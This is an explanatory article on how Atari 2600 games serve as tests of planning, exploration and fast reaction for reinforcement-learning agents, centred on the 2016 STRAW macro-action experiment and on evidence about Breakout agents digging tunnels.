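# Atari games as tests of planning, exploration and fast reaction

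## How Atari games became tests for learning agents

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console that went on sale in 1977. Since 2012, researchers have used its games to compare reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. Such a program, called an agent, receives the screen image, controls a simulated joystick and tries to raise the score.

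Besides ranking agents, researchers used the games to judge particular abilities. In a 2016 experiment on eight games, researchers separated Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar, which reward planning and structured exploration, from games such as Breakout, which test quick and precise reaction. Such descriptions are common, but they group together abilities that a game can test separately. Telling these abilities apart requires some knowledge of the software, how agents learn, and the settings behind a published score.

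### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented the software on which nearly all of this work runs. The software, known as ALE, is built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the console, and gives every game the same interface. The agent receives each frame as an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It then chooses one of 18 actions, because the joystick has three positions on each of its two axes and a single button that is either pressed or not (3 × 3 × 2). Games run at 60 frames a second in real time, but the emulator can run them at up to 6,000. The reward at each step is typically the change in the score, and an episode lasts from a reset until the game is over.

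Bellemare and colleagues chose commercial games as tests because they were varied, challenging for people, and not designed with a particular algorithm in mind. The team tuned its methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. Later work settled on a suite of 57. Researchers normally use the same algorithm across the suite but train it from scratch on each game, so a result "on 57 games" describes 57 separately trained players, one for each game.

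The ALE can also save the state of a game and return to it. This lets a program try a sequence of joystick moves, see the result, then rewind and try another, though most learning agents do not use this feature.

### How an agent learns from the score

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. A reactive policy picks an action based on what is on the screen now, without planning later steps.

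To find a good policy, many agents estimate values. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then carries on with its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the situation, a the action, r₁ the next reward, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives 100 decisions from now keeps about 37% of its weight. At 15 decisions a second, a common rate, 100 decisions take less than seven seconds, and a point more than a minute away has almost no weight. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally do better when they maximise the discounted sum, even though researchers judge them on the undiscounted score.

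Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with a target, which is the reward it just got plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose the old estimate was 2, the reward is 1 and the best next action has an estimated value of 3. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and the agent moves its estimate a little way from 2 towards 3.97. Using an estimate in the target is called bootstrapping, which *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes as a central idea of the field. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from a reward to the moves that led up to it. A purely reactive policy can therefore appear to plan ahead, because the values it learned in training already account for later consequences.

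The screen has far too many possible states for a table of values, so DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the values with a neural network. Three layers detect local patterns in the image, another layer combines them, and the network outputs one value for each action. DQN trains on a store of past experience so that successive updates do not all come from the same few seconds of play. A second copy of the network, updated less often, supplies the training targets, which keeps learning stable. DQN also reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1. This lets the same settings work across games, but a 10-point prize and a 1,000-point prize count the same in training.

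A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so agents are usually given the last four frames together, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses the same input. DQN's network is feed-forward, so its output depends only on those four frames. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can also use information from earlier frames.

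DQN also has no environment model, which would predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action. The emulator can serve as a perfect model because it has save and restore commands. Other agents learn a model from experience.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would rarely discover anything better. The standard solution is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the one that looks best. In structured exploration, the agent tries coherent sequences of actions, such as crossing a room, rather than single random moves.

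### What stands behind a published score

Agents rarely choose a new action on every frame. The software repeats each action for several frames, commonly four, which gives 15 decisions a second. This technique, called action repeat or frame skip, makes learning easier but slows the agent's reactions. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows an enemy shot in the game Assault that appears and hits the player within about six frames. With an action repeat of four, the agent has time for one decision, perhaps two.

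The original ALE was also deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same game. Machado and colleagues showed how much this mattered with the Brute, an algorithm that repeats the best sequence of actions it has found and occasionally departs from it at random. In Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN. They then introduced sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's average fell to 148 points, while DQN's was almost unchanged at 687. Results with and without sticky actions are therefore hard to compare, particularly in games where a fixed sequence of actions could earn a high score.

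The agent also introduces randomness. Its network starts from random numbers and it explores partly at random, so researchers repeat the training with several seeds, each an independent run with its own random numbers. Scores can vary widely between runs. In Beam Rider with sticky actions, Machado and colleagues measured an average score of 4,552 for DQN, with a standard deviation between runs of 849. A single run of another agent that scored 5,000 would therefore be very little evidence that it was better than DQN.

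Finally, points in one game mean nothing in another. The human-normalised score puts them on a common scale:

(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1, or 100%, matches a human tester. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference values, with the human scores taken from professional players. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so an agent with 100 points scores (100 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 3.41, or 341%. In Ms. Pac-Man, the reference values are 307.3 and 6,951.6, so an agent with 2,000 points has a normalised score of only 25%, despite having twenty times as many points as the Breakout agent.

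"Human-level" on Atari always means the level of a particular reference player, so an agent's relative score depends heavily on who that player was. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the professional reference score is 42,054.7, while the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues recruited averaged 156. Measured from the random-play score of 68.4, an agent with 1,000 points is at 2% of the professional's level and above 1,000% of the beginner's.

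### Where trained agents stand

DeepMind (2020) reported that its Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games, including some on which every earlier deep-learning agent had failed. Researchers have since turned to building agents that do well with less experience and computing power. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that their agent Dreamer outperformed MuZero, an earlier agent that searches ahead with a learned model, across the 57 games taken together. Dreamer had 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play, and the games used sticky actions.

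Agents still struggle with the hard games on that budget. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested their agent Wayfarer on ten games where progress has been slowest. Wayfarer plays one copy of the game at a time and learns its own reusable skills. Its median human-normalised score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54, roughly level with Dreamer. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in Pitfall!.

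Fu and colleagues had general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and text, play 20 Atari games in 30-second runs. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both since superseded. For 16 of the games, an agent trained specifically on that game was available, and that agent came first on 14 of them.

### Three demands that a game can make

A low score does not show which ability an agent lacked. An invented game about a courier helps to distinguish three abilities it might have lacked: looking ahead, finding rewards, and acting fast and precisely.

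In this version, the courier stands between two islands, each at the end of a bridge that collapses after one crossing. The left island has one coin, close by, and no other way off. The right island has five coins and a second bridge that leads to the left island. Going right first collects all six coins, while going left first collects one and strands the courier. Nothing moves until the player does, and even aimless wandering earns points. The only difficulty is that the nearest coin is the wrong one to take first, so the game tests only the ability to look ahead.

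The next example replaces the islands with a row of twenty rooms. Each room has four doors, three of which lead back to the start, and the only prize lies beyond the last room. There is still no hurry and no trade-off to weigh, so the whole problem is exploration. An agent that picks doors at random gets through about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. Q-learning doesn't help before the first success, because there is no reward to pass backwards. An agent that remembered which doors it had tried, and always returned to the furthest room before trying a new one, would make at most sixty wrong choices. Researchers call the reward sparse when points come only after a long correct sequence like this one, and dense when they come often during play.

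In the last version, coins fall from the top of the screen one at a time, and the courier can catch each one if it sets off at once and stops in exactly the right place. Random play catches a few, so the agent soon learns that catching coins earns reward. The best policy is to move under the falling coin. An agent could follow that policy and still miss coins because its action repeat is too coarse or its estimate of the coin's position is slightly off.

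Atari games mix demands for planning, exploration and fast reaction. In Seaquest, the player has to shoot and dodge while also picking up swimmers and surfacing before the air runs out. Calling a game a "planning game" or a "reaction game" is a claim about which demand holds agents back, and the answer can differ between agents.

### Two meanings of planning

The word "planning" adds a confusion of its own, because researchers use it for two different activities.

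One approach is lookahead search, in which the agent simulates possible futures, with a model or with the emulator, and picks the action that leads to the best of them. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the design back to early computer chess, where a search function generates continuations and an evaluation function scores the resulting positions. Exhaustive search can look only a short way ahead on the Atari. With 18 actions at each of 60 frames, one second of lookahead takes 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, simulated steps. Bellemare and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps per frame and let the agent act every five frames, which gave exhaustive search about a third of a second of lookahead. UCT, which concentrates its simulations on the more promising branches, looked much further ahead and scored 5,132 in Seaquest, compared with 288 for exhaustive search and 665 for the best learning agent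 of the time.

Between them, the two search methods beat every learning agent and simple baseline on 49 of 55 games. Four of the six exceptions had sparse rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A perfect model of the game was not enough there, because a search cannot tell which move is better when it finds no points within its reach. This is fairly direct evidence that looking ahead and finding rewards are separate problems in real games as well as invented ones.

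The other activity is following an action plan, a sequence of actions that the agent produces in advance and may carry out without observing the game again. The vision-language models in the test by Fu and colleagues worked this way. Each time a model received an image of the screen, it output one to ten actions, and the software executed them in order, for up to thirty frames, before showing the model the result.

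Searching simulated futures and committing to a plan are separate activities. UCT searched thousands of futures, took one action and then searched again, so it never committed to a plan. A network can write a plan without comparing any simulated futures. Dreamer does neither when it plays. It trains its policy on imagined sequences from its learned model, but Hafner and colleagues state that it then acts without lookahead. The 2016 experiment on eight games tested an agent that writes action plans. A good score for that agent is evidence that committing to a course of action helped in a game, but not that the game needs search.

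## The 2016 experiment that sorted eight games

A team at Google DeepMind built the agent in the 2016 experiment, the Strategic Attentive Writer (STRAW), to discover macro-actions. A macro-action is a sequence of joystick actions that the agent carries out as one decision. In *Strategic Attentive Writer for Learning Macro-Actions*, Vezhnevets, Mnih and colleagues (2016) argued that an agent could explore and learn faster if it found useful sequences. Earlier methods usually relied on a person to define subgoals and attach extra rewards to them, whereas STRAW learns from the game's own score.

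A macro-action is a simple kind of option, a learned skill with its own policy and stopping rule. Options in general can respond to the screen while they run, but STRAW fixes the action probabilities for a macro-action when it begins and doesn't observe the game again until the macro-action ends.

### How STRAW writes and follows a plan

STRAW keeps a table of numbers, the action plan, with one row for each action and one column for each of the next 500 steps. A high number means that the agent is likely to take that action at that step. To act, STRAW converts the first column into probabilities and draws an action from them:

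P(a) = exp(A[a, 0]) / (sum of exp(A[b, 0]) over all actions b)

Here A[a, 0] is the plan's entry for action a at the current step.

A second table, the commitment plan, has a single row with the probability of replanning at each future step. STRAW uses this table to sample a gate, g, which is either 0 (keep following the plan) or 1 (replan).

When g is 0, a shift operator moves both plans forward by one step. It deletes the first column of each, slides the others one place to the left and adds a column of zeros at the end. STRAW doesn't process the screen on these steps, which saves computing time.

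When g is 1, STRAW updates both plans as follows:

1. A convolutional network reduces the screen image to a list of features.
2. From these features, STRAW calculates which part of the plan to work on: a position in time, a spacing and a degree of blur. It reads a patch of ten columns there. Wide spacing covers a long stretch of the future coarsely, and narrow spacing covers a short stretch in detail.
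3. A small network combines that patch with the screen features and produces a new patch.
4. STRAW places the new patch at the same position and spacing, and adds it to the old plan, which has meanwhile shifted by one step.
5. STRAW overwrites the commitment plan. It picks one future step at which it is certain to replan, and a learned constant sets the chance of replanning sooner.

Steps 2 to 4 are the attentive reading and writing that the agent's name refers to. STRAW applies to stretches of time a technique from image generation, where a network works on one region of a picture at a time.

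Suppose the courier from the earlier examples is walking along a corridor towards a ladder and can go left, right or up. Each cell below lists an action's entries for the current step and the next three.

| Step | Gate | Left | Right | Up | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | Right (91%) |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 0 | Right (91%) |
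| 3 | 1 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | Left (95%) |
| 4 | 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | Left (95%) |

At step 1 the way is clear, so the courier writes a plan to go right twice and then climb. It sets the chance of replanning at 10% for step 2 and 100% for step 3. At step 2 the gate is 0, so the courier doesn't replan, and the plan moves along by one place. At step 3 the courier looks at the screen again and sees that an enemy is now on the ladder. The courier adds 6 to the first two entries for "left". Climbing is still in the plan, but retreating now has a much higher probability. At step 4 the gate is 0 again, and the courier keeps retreating.

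If the enemy had appeared at step 2, the courier would still have walked on. Committing to a macro-action delays the courier's reaction, and longer macro-actions delay it more.

STRAW trains with A3C, a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. An action becomes more likely when the rewards that follow it exceed the agent's own estimate. STRAW adds a penalty on replanning:

loss at each step = A3C loss + λ × (probability of replanning at the next step)

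A larger λ (lambda) pushes the agent to commit for longer. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) later explained that researchers usually need some pressure of this kind because agents that learn their own options tend to use a single option for the whole game or switch options at every step.

### Adding noise to whole plans

The team also built an explorer version, STRAWe, with a noisy channel between the screen features and the planner. The features set the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the planner receives 128 numbers drawn at random from it. A further penalty grows as the distribution moves away from mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which discourages the network from shrinking the noise to zero.

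Under epsilon-greedy exploration, a random action lasts for one step and the agent may undo it on the next. In STRAWe, one random draw changes a plan that the agent follows for several steps, so it experiences the result of a series of unusual actions. Vezhnevets and colleagues called this structured exploration.

The machine learning conference NIPS accepted *Strategic Attentive Writer for Learning Macro-Actions* in 2016 and published six reviews of it. One reviewer objected to the term "structured exploration" because the method only adds noise to an internal representation. The objection is fair for the noise alone, but the exploration gets some structure because the agent commits to a plan, which makes the effect of the noise last.

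### The design of the experiment

Before turning to Atari, the team tried STRAWe on random mazes. The trained agent tended to replan at some corners and near junctions, where a new decision is most useful. In a larger maze, the researchers moved the goal further away as training went on, and the reward of a standard recurrent network fell well below the best possible, while STRAWe's stayed close to it. One NIPS reviewer thought the agent might only have learned to repeat the same action several times, and suggested comparing STRAWe with a recurrent network that had common action sequences built in.

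For the Atari test, Vezhnevets and colleagues chose seven games that they thought required some planning and exploration: Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar, Alien, Hero, Q-bert and Crazy Climber. They added Breakout, which they considered reactive, as a "sanity check". If STRAW worked for the reasons they proposed, it should have had little advantage there.

The experiment compared STRAW and STRAWe with two simpler agents. One was a feed-forward network, and the other used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. All four agents had the same image-processing layers, were trained with A3C, and repeated each action for four frames.

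The team ran 200 experiments for each method, each with randomly chosen training settings, and reported the average of the best five agents. Training lasted 500 epochs of four million frames each, or two billion in total. That is more than a year of continuous play, and ten times as many frames as Dreamer later used to learn each game.

Averaging the best five of 200 experiments shows what a method can achieve when its settings suit the game, but not what a typical run achieves. It could also favour STRAW slightly, because STRAW's experiments varied more settings and so covered a wider range of behaviour. The baselines varied only the learning rate and a bonus for keeping actions random, while STRAW also varied the sizes of the penalties for replanning and for the noisy channel.

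### What the agents scored

Two sets of scores exist. The team released a preprint in June 2016, and then revised the table for the conference in December, averaging over 100 runs of the top five agents. These are the conference scores:

| Game | STRAWe | STRAW | LSTM | Feed-forward | STRAWe ÷ LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 8,074 | 4,138 | 1,409 | 1,543 | 5.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,673 | 6,557 | 4,135 | 2,302 | 1.6 |
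| Amidar | 1,833 | 2,120 | 1,382 | 1,235 | 1.3 |
| Crazy Climber | 142,686 | 144,004 | 128,351 | 128,146 | 1.1 |
| Alien | 3,191 | 2,632 | 2,917 | 2,302 | 1.1 |
| Q-bert | 23,430 | 21,350 | 21,591 | 22,281 | 1.1 |
| Hero | 36,948 | 35,692 | 35,642 | 39,610 | 1.0 |
| Breakout | 363 | 423 | 632 | 95 | 0.6 |

The figures in the preprint by Vezhnevets and colleagues, which later papers also quote, show the same broad pattern. STRAWe scored 8,108 in Frostbite, 6.3 times the LSTM's 1,281. It also beat the LSTM in Ms. Pac-Man, by 6,902 to 4,227, and in Amidar, by 2,022 to 1,392, though plain STRAW scored 2,223 in Amidar. In Breakout, the LSTM scored higher, with 644 to STRAWe's 386.

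Some scores changed between the preprint and the conference version, which gives a rough idea of how reliable they are. The feed-forward network's score in Frostbite rose from 946 to 1,543, moving it from below the LSTM to above it. In Breakout, STRAWe beat plain STRAW by 386 to 344 in the preprint but lost to it by 363 to 423 in the conference version. Vezhnevets and colleagues noted that this last difference was smaller than the variation in scores. STRAWe's lead over the LSTM in Frostbite is far too large for changes like these to erase, but a 10% gap in this table means little.

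The table supports the division between planning games and reactive games much less than the choice of games might suggest. Only three of the seven planning games show a large gain. In both Q-bert and Alien, STRAWe beat the LSTM by 9%, while plain STRAW scored slightly below it. In Hero, the feed-forward network scored highest, despite having neither a memory nor a plan. Vezhnevets and colleagues called this result surprising and suggested that the network might have benefited from having fewer parameters to learn.

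The team had also assigned the labels by judgement, without measuring how much planning each game required. A NIPS reviewer asked whether the games were cherry-picked and pointed out that Montezuma's Revenge, an obvious candidate for this kind of agent, was missing. The usual grouping of Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar is therefore partly based on the results. Someone with only the original labels could not have predicted that Amidar would benefit and that Alien, also a maze game with enemies to avoid, would not.

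### How much came from commitment

Plain STRAW has no noisy channel, so its scores help separate the effect of the plan from that of the noise. In the preprint's Frostbite results, the score rose from 1,281 for the LSTM to 4,394 for STRAW, then to 8,108 for STRAWe. Adding the plan multiplied the score by 3.4, and adding the noise multiplied it by a further 1.8.

In Ms. Pac-Man, plain STRAW scored 2,503 points more than the LSTM and STRAWe scored 2,675 more, so noise added only 172. In Amidar, noise lowered the score in both versions of the table. A phrase such as "planning and structured exploration" therefore covers three different cases. Both helped in Frostbite, planning accounted for most of the gain in Ms. Pac-Man, and only planning helped in Amidar.

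Even plain STRAW differs from the LSTM in several ways. Its plan stores information from earlier screens, its attention mechanism spreads each observation over many future steps, and it has no LSTM. To isolate the effect of committing to a plan, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained two altered versions of STRAW on Ms. Pac-Man. One replanned at every step, and the other committed for a random number of steps between zero and four. They concluded that learning when to replan helped, and that replanning at every step needed more data and computation.

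One NIPS reviewer read the same comparison differently and wrote that random replanning seemed to do as well as regular STRAW. If the reviewer was right, the agent gained from committing to a plan for short stretches, and learning when to replan added little. A longer action repeat might then have provided some of the same benefit. The conference version added the same comparison for Frostbite and kept the original conclusion. All these runs stopped after 100 epochs, a fifth of the main experiment's length, so they might show faster early learning rather than a higher final score.

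Two further tests on Ms. Pac-Man varied the size of STRAW's components. A finer action patch, which allows more complicated changes to the plan, improved the score. In the preprint, a wider noisy channel also generally helped, though the benefit soon levelled off.

No test separated structured exploration from the other effects of noise. Noise during training can make a network less dependent on small details of its input, and a reviewer asked whether this could explain the improvement. An LSTM with the same noisy channel would have been a useful comparison. If its Frostbite score had also doubled, it would have been hard to credit the improvement to structured exploration.

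The conditions may also have suited an agent that commits to a series of actions. The experiment came a year before sticky actions, when the emulator was still deterministic. The same actions from the same state always had the same result, so an agent took less of a risk when it stopped observing the game.

### The explanation for Breakout

Vezhnevets and colleagues said STRAW did worse in Breakout because the game requires "fast reaction and action precision, rather than planning or exploration". They noted that STRAW still played very well, since human players score below 100.

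The researchers' best evidence is the share of time the agent spent following an existing plan, which they measured for the best STRAWe agent in four games. In Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar, this share increased during training and levelled off after about 200 epochs. In Breakout, the agent continued to replan often. The training objective penalised replanning in every game, so frequent observation presumably gained the agent enough points in Breakout to outweigh the penalty.

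That inference is uncertain, however, because the penalty varied by a factor of 10,000 across the experiments and the team looked only at the best agent in each game. The best Breakout agent may have replanned often because it happened to have a tiny penalty. This would still suggest that commitment hurts in Breakout, but the frequent replanning would result from how the team selected agents, not from one agent adapting to the game.

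The feed-forward network's score also fits the explanation poorly. It chose a new action at every step, as the LSTM did, but scored 95 against the LSTM's 632, so frequent decisions were clearly not enough for a high score. The LSTM's memory may have helped it track the ball, and STRAW on Atari had no memory apart from its plans. The experiment lacked a version of STRAW that replanned at every step in Breakout. A score near 632 would have shown that commitment to plans was the problem, while a score near 400 would have suggested that the cause lay elsewhere in the design.

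Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017) provided an independent check in *Learning to Repeat*. Their agent, FiGAR, chooses both an action and how many steps to repeat it, from 1 to 30, and cannot stop early. They added this ability to an A3C agent with an LSTM and compared it with the ordinary version. If committing to actions hurt play in Breakout and helped in Frostbite, FiGAR should have scored lower than the ordinary agent in Breakout and higher in Frostbite. Instead, it scored 814 in Breakout, compared with the ordinary agent's 555, and almost the same in Frostbite, 310 compared with 307. It scored 43% higher in Amidar and 27% lower in Q-bert.

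FiGAR can only repeat one action, whereas STRAW can commit to a varied sequence, such as several jumps in different directions. FiGAR may have been unable to express the sequences that Frostbite rewards. In Breakout, FiGAR could hold an action while the ball was far away and make short decisions when it came close. This result is consistent with the claim that Breakout needs precision, but it shows that a game that needs precision can also reward commitment at the right moments.

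The FeUdal Networks agent that Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced in 2017 complicates the explanation further. One part, the Manager, sets a goal about ten steps ahead, and another, the Worker, pursues it while choosing a new action at every step. The agent never stops observing the game. It strongly outperformed LSTM agents in Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar, and by a factor of seven in Frostbite, but it lost to an LSTM in Breakout.

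Slow reactions from blind commitment cannot explain that loss. This time the team argued that Breakout does not require an agent to connect actions with distant rewards, so an agent does better by concentrating on immediate ones. The best LSTM in Breakout had a discount factor of 0.95, which leaves a reward 100 decisions away with less than 1% of its weight. The 2017 results also repeated the doubtful part of the original sorting, with all agents doing equally well in Hero and the LSTM winning in Alien.

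### What became of learned macro-actions

Later work has had mixed success with macro-actions. *Action abstractions for amortized sampling* (2024) attributes this to how well the action sequences fit the task. Macro-actions can also make exploration harder, because each one adds a choice at every decision. Hosu, Rebedea and Pascanu (2025), in *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions*, explain the trade-off between fewer decisions and more choices by noting that f choices at each of N decisions give f^N sequences to explore. A game with four actions and six decisions has 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Adding 32 macro-actions raises this to 36³ = 46,656, even if they halve the number of decisions.

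Hosu and colleagues added the 32 most common action sequences from recordings of human play to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Scores fell in Breakout, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. The team then made the agent share what it learned among similar actions, and all three scores rose above those of the original agent. Breakout improved most in percentage terms, from 380 to 884, while Frostbite rose from 4,141 to 5,567 and Ms. Pac-Man from 2,570 to 2,967.

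Part of the gain in Breakout seems to come from sharing what the agent learns, whatever the macro-actions contain, although by the 2016 reasoning the gain would make Breakout the game that most rewards macro-actions. When the team replaced each human sequence with a random one with a probability of 75%, the agent still scored 504 in Breakout, well above the original agent's 380. In Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, the same change pushed the scores below those of the original agent.

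Some researchers returned to options that can react while they run, including Lintunen and Machado with their 2026 agent Wayfarer. Others kept long plans but had the agent replan before finishing them. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) describes a planner that searches over learned macro-actions, carries out only the first action of the one it selects, and then plans again. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) tests the same idea on Atari. Scores improved as the plans grew longer, even though the agent carried out only the first action of each, and this was more robust than carrying out the whole sequence.

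## Breakout: fast reaction, precise aim and the tunnel behind the wall

Vezhnevets and colleagues explained STRAWe's low score in Breakout by calling it a game of fast reaction. That description fits much of what the player does, but it treats several abilities as one. The best-known behaviour of any agent in Breakout, digging a tunnel to send the ball behind the wall, looks more like strategy.

### The rules and the case for the label

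Atari released Breakout in arcades in 1976 and for the 2600 console in 1978. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, which disappear when hit. Bricks are worth one point in the bottom two rows, four in the middle two and seven in the top two. Each row has 18 bricks, so a full wall is worth 432 points, and the player wins by clearing two walls. The player has five lives and loses one each time the ball gets past the paddle (*JAXtari*, 2026).

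The ball travels in straight lines, and its angle after a paddle hit depends on where it strikes the paddle, so the player can aim. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) notes that the ball's speed changes with the number of bounces so far, which the screen doesn't show. An agent can judge the current speed from a few consecutive frames, but it can't tell when the speed will next change unless it counts the bounces.

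Rewards in Breakout are dense. Even random play breaks a brick or two per game, so an agent soon learns that returning the ball earns points. The best action is nearly always to move the paddle toward where the ball will land. In this respect, Breakout resembles the courier game with falling coins.

### How many decisions fit into one fall

Suppose the ball takes 60 frames (one second) to fall from the wall to the paddle early in the game, and 30 frames once it has sped up. Suppose also the paddle is 16 pixels wide and moves three pixels per frame. These round numbers are illustrative, not measured. The table gives the number of complete decisions during a fall and the shortest distance the paddle can move.

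| Action repeat | Decisions in a slow fall | Decisions in a fast fall | Shortest paddle move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 3 pixels |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 12 pixels |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 24 pixels |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 60 pixels |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 180 pixels |

The last column matters more at the usual settings, because even seven decisions are enough to reach a known spot. With an action repeat of 4, the paddle can stop every 12 pixels, and since it is 16 pixels wide, it can cover any landing place. With an action repeat of 8, it stops every 24 pixels and leaves gaps of 8 pixels. A third of the landing places are then out of reach from a given starting position, however well the agent predicts the ball. The same happens at an action repeat of 4 if the paddle shrinks to half its width, so an agent can miss even when it has plenty of time to move.

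An agent can safely follow an action plan without observing the screen while the ball's landing place is certain. To move 48 pixels to the right, for example, it can hold the joystick right for four decisions. This becomes risky when the plan extends past the next paddle hit. If the ball leaves the paddle moving sideways half a pixel per frame faster than the agent expected, then after a rise and fall of 120 frames it lands 60 pixels off, nearly four paddle widths, and the agent loses a life.

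### Whether agents aim for the tunnel

Mnih and colleagues, who presented DQN in *Nature* in 2015, highlighted behaviour that seems to need more than quick reactions. Their agent dug a tunnel through the wall so that the ball could get behind it. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking many bricks in quick succession without having to be hit by the paddle. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) remark that perhaps no other high-level strategy has been written about more.

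An agent could learn to dig a tunnel without lookahead search. The wall is six bricks deep, and every brick on the way through earns a reward. If 30 decisions pass between hits, the agent breaks through 150 decisions after hitting the first brick. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards behind the wall have about 22% of their weight at the first brick and 74% one shot before the breakthrough. Q-learning can pass that value back to the shots that lead to the tunnel. DQN counts every brick as 1 in training, so the seven-point bricks at the top would give it no extra reward. The tunnel's advantage would be that the agent could break many bricks quickly and safely.

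The winning LSTM in the 2017 FeUdal Networks experiment used a discount factor of 0.95. When it started digging, the rewards behind the wall therefore had only 0.05% of their full weight, so they are very unlikely to be why it started tunnels.

Researchers have often supported claims about tunnels with saliency maps, which are heat maps of how strongly each part of the screen affects a network's output. In one map, the gap in the wall is highlighted, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested this interpretation on an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The study used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Breakout that lets researchers change the state of the game and resume play.

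If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues moved it. They shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. They then moved the ball and paddle left as well, in case the paddle's position explained the difference, but the original pattern still did not return. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so it was poor evidence that the agent had a general idea of a tunnel. The researchers also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three of those claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

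This test shows that a bright tunnel on a saliency map does not prove the agent is aiming for it. But it measured the network's sensitivity to parts of an image, not where the agent sent the ball. Foley, Tosch and colleagues had already run a more direct test in *ToyBox* (2018). They removed all but one brick from a column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel, and measured how long an agent took to complete it. They repeated this for every brick in the wall, with 30 trials per brick. The agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

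The median time to finish a tunnel ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others, whereas an agent that aims for tunnels should finish one quickly wherever it is. The team also tested two agents trained with PPO, another method that adjusts action probabilities directly. One, trained for 10 million steps, tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the other, trained for 50 million, tended to send it to the centre column. Both did this whatever the wall looked like, and Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the agents were exploiting tunnels. When Tosch and colleagues repeated the test in 2019, they again found one central column that the agent cleared very quickly.

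The agents were much better at returning the ball than at aiming it. Foley and colleagues launched the ball at angles all around the circle, including many the agents had probably never encountered in training. Horizontal launches never reached the bricks or the paddle. At every other angle, the agent with more training cleared the whole wall in at least one of 30 trials. It had more trouble with vertical launches, sometimes bouncing the ball straight up and down in the middle of the screen without making progress.

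That agent averaged 777 points out of a possible 864, so an agent can nearly finish Breakout without being able to aim at a chosen brick. It can also dig a tunnel by accident, because a ball that keeps returning to the same column eventually gets through. None of these tests used the DQN agent from 2015. It may have valued tunnels more than the PPO agents did, but neither a recording of it digging a tunnel nor a high score can show that.

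### Reaction speed as a setting

The need for quick reactions also depends on how researchers set up the game. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) trained agents on six games with 0, 20, 60 or 180 skipped frames between decisions. They used neuroevolution, which breeds networks over many generations and keeps those that score well. Agents did best at Breakout and Pong with few skipped frames, and at 180, a pause of three seconds, every Breakout agent scored zero. Braylan and colleagues explained that both games need fine movements to reach every position where the paddle can block the ball.

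In the other four games, agents scored higher with long pauses between decisions. They did best at 180 skipped frames in Seaquest and at 60 in Space Invaders and Beam Rider, although all three games involve shooting at moving enemies. A game can therefore look fast and still reward an agent that decides once a second. However, these agents were not strong players, reaching 34.2 points in Breakout compared with 168 for the DQN of the time. Each run's score was also the best single episode so far, which favours lucky games. The ranking of settings might be different for better agents.

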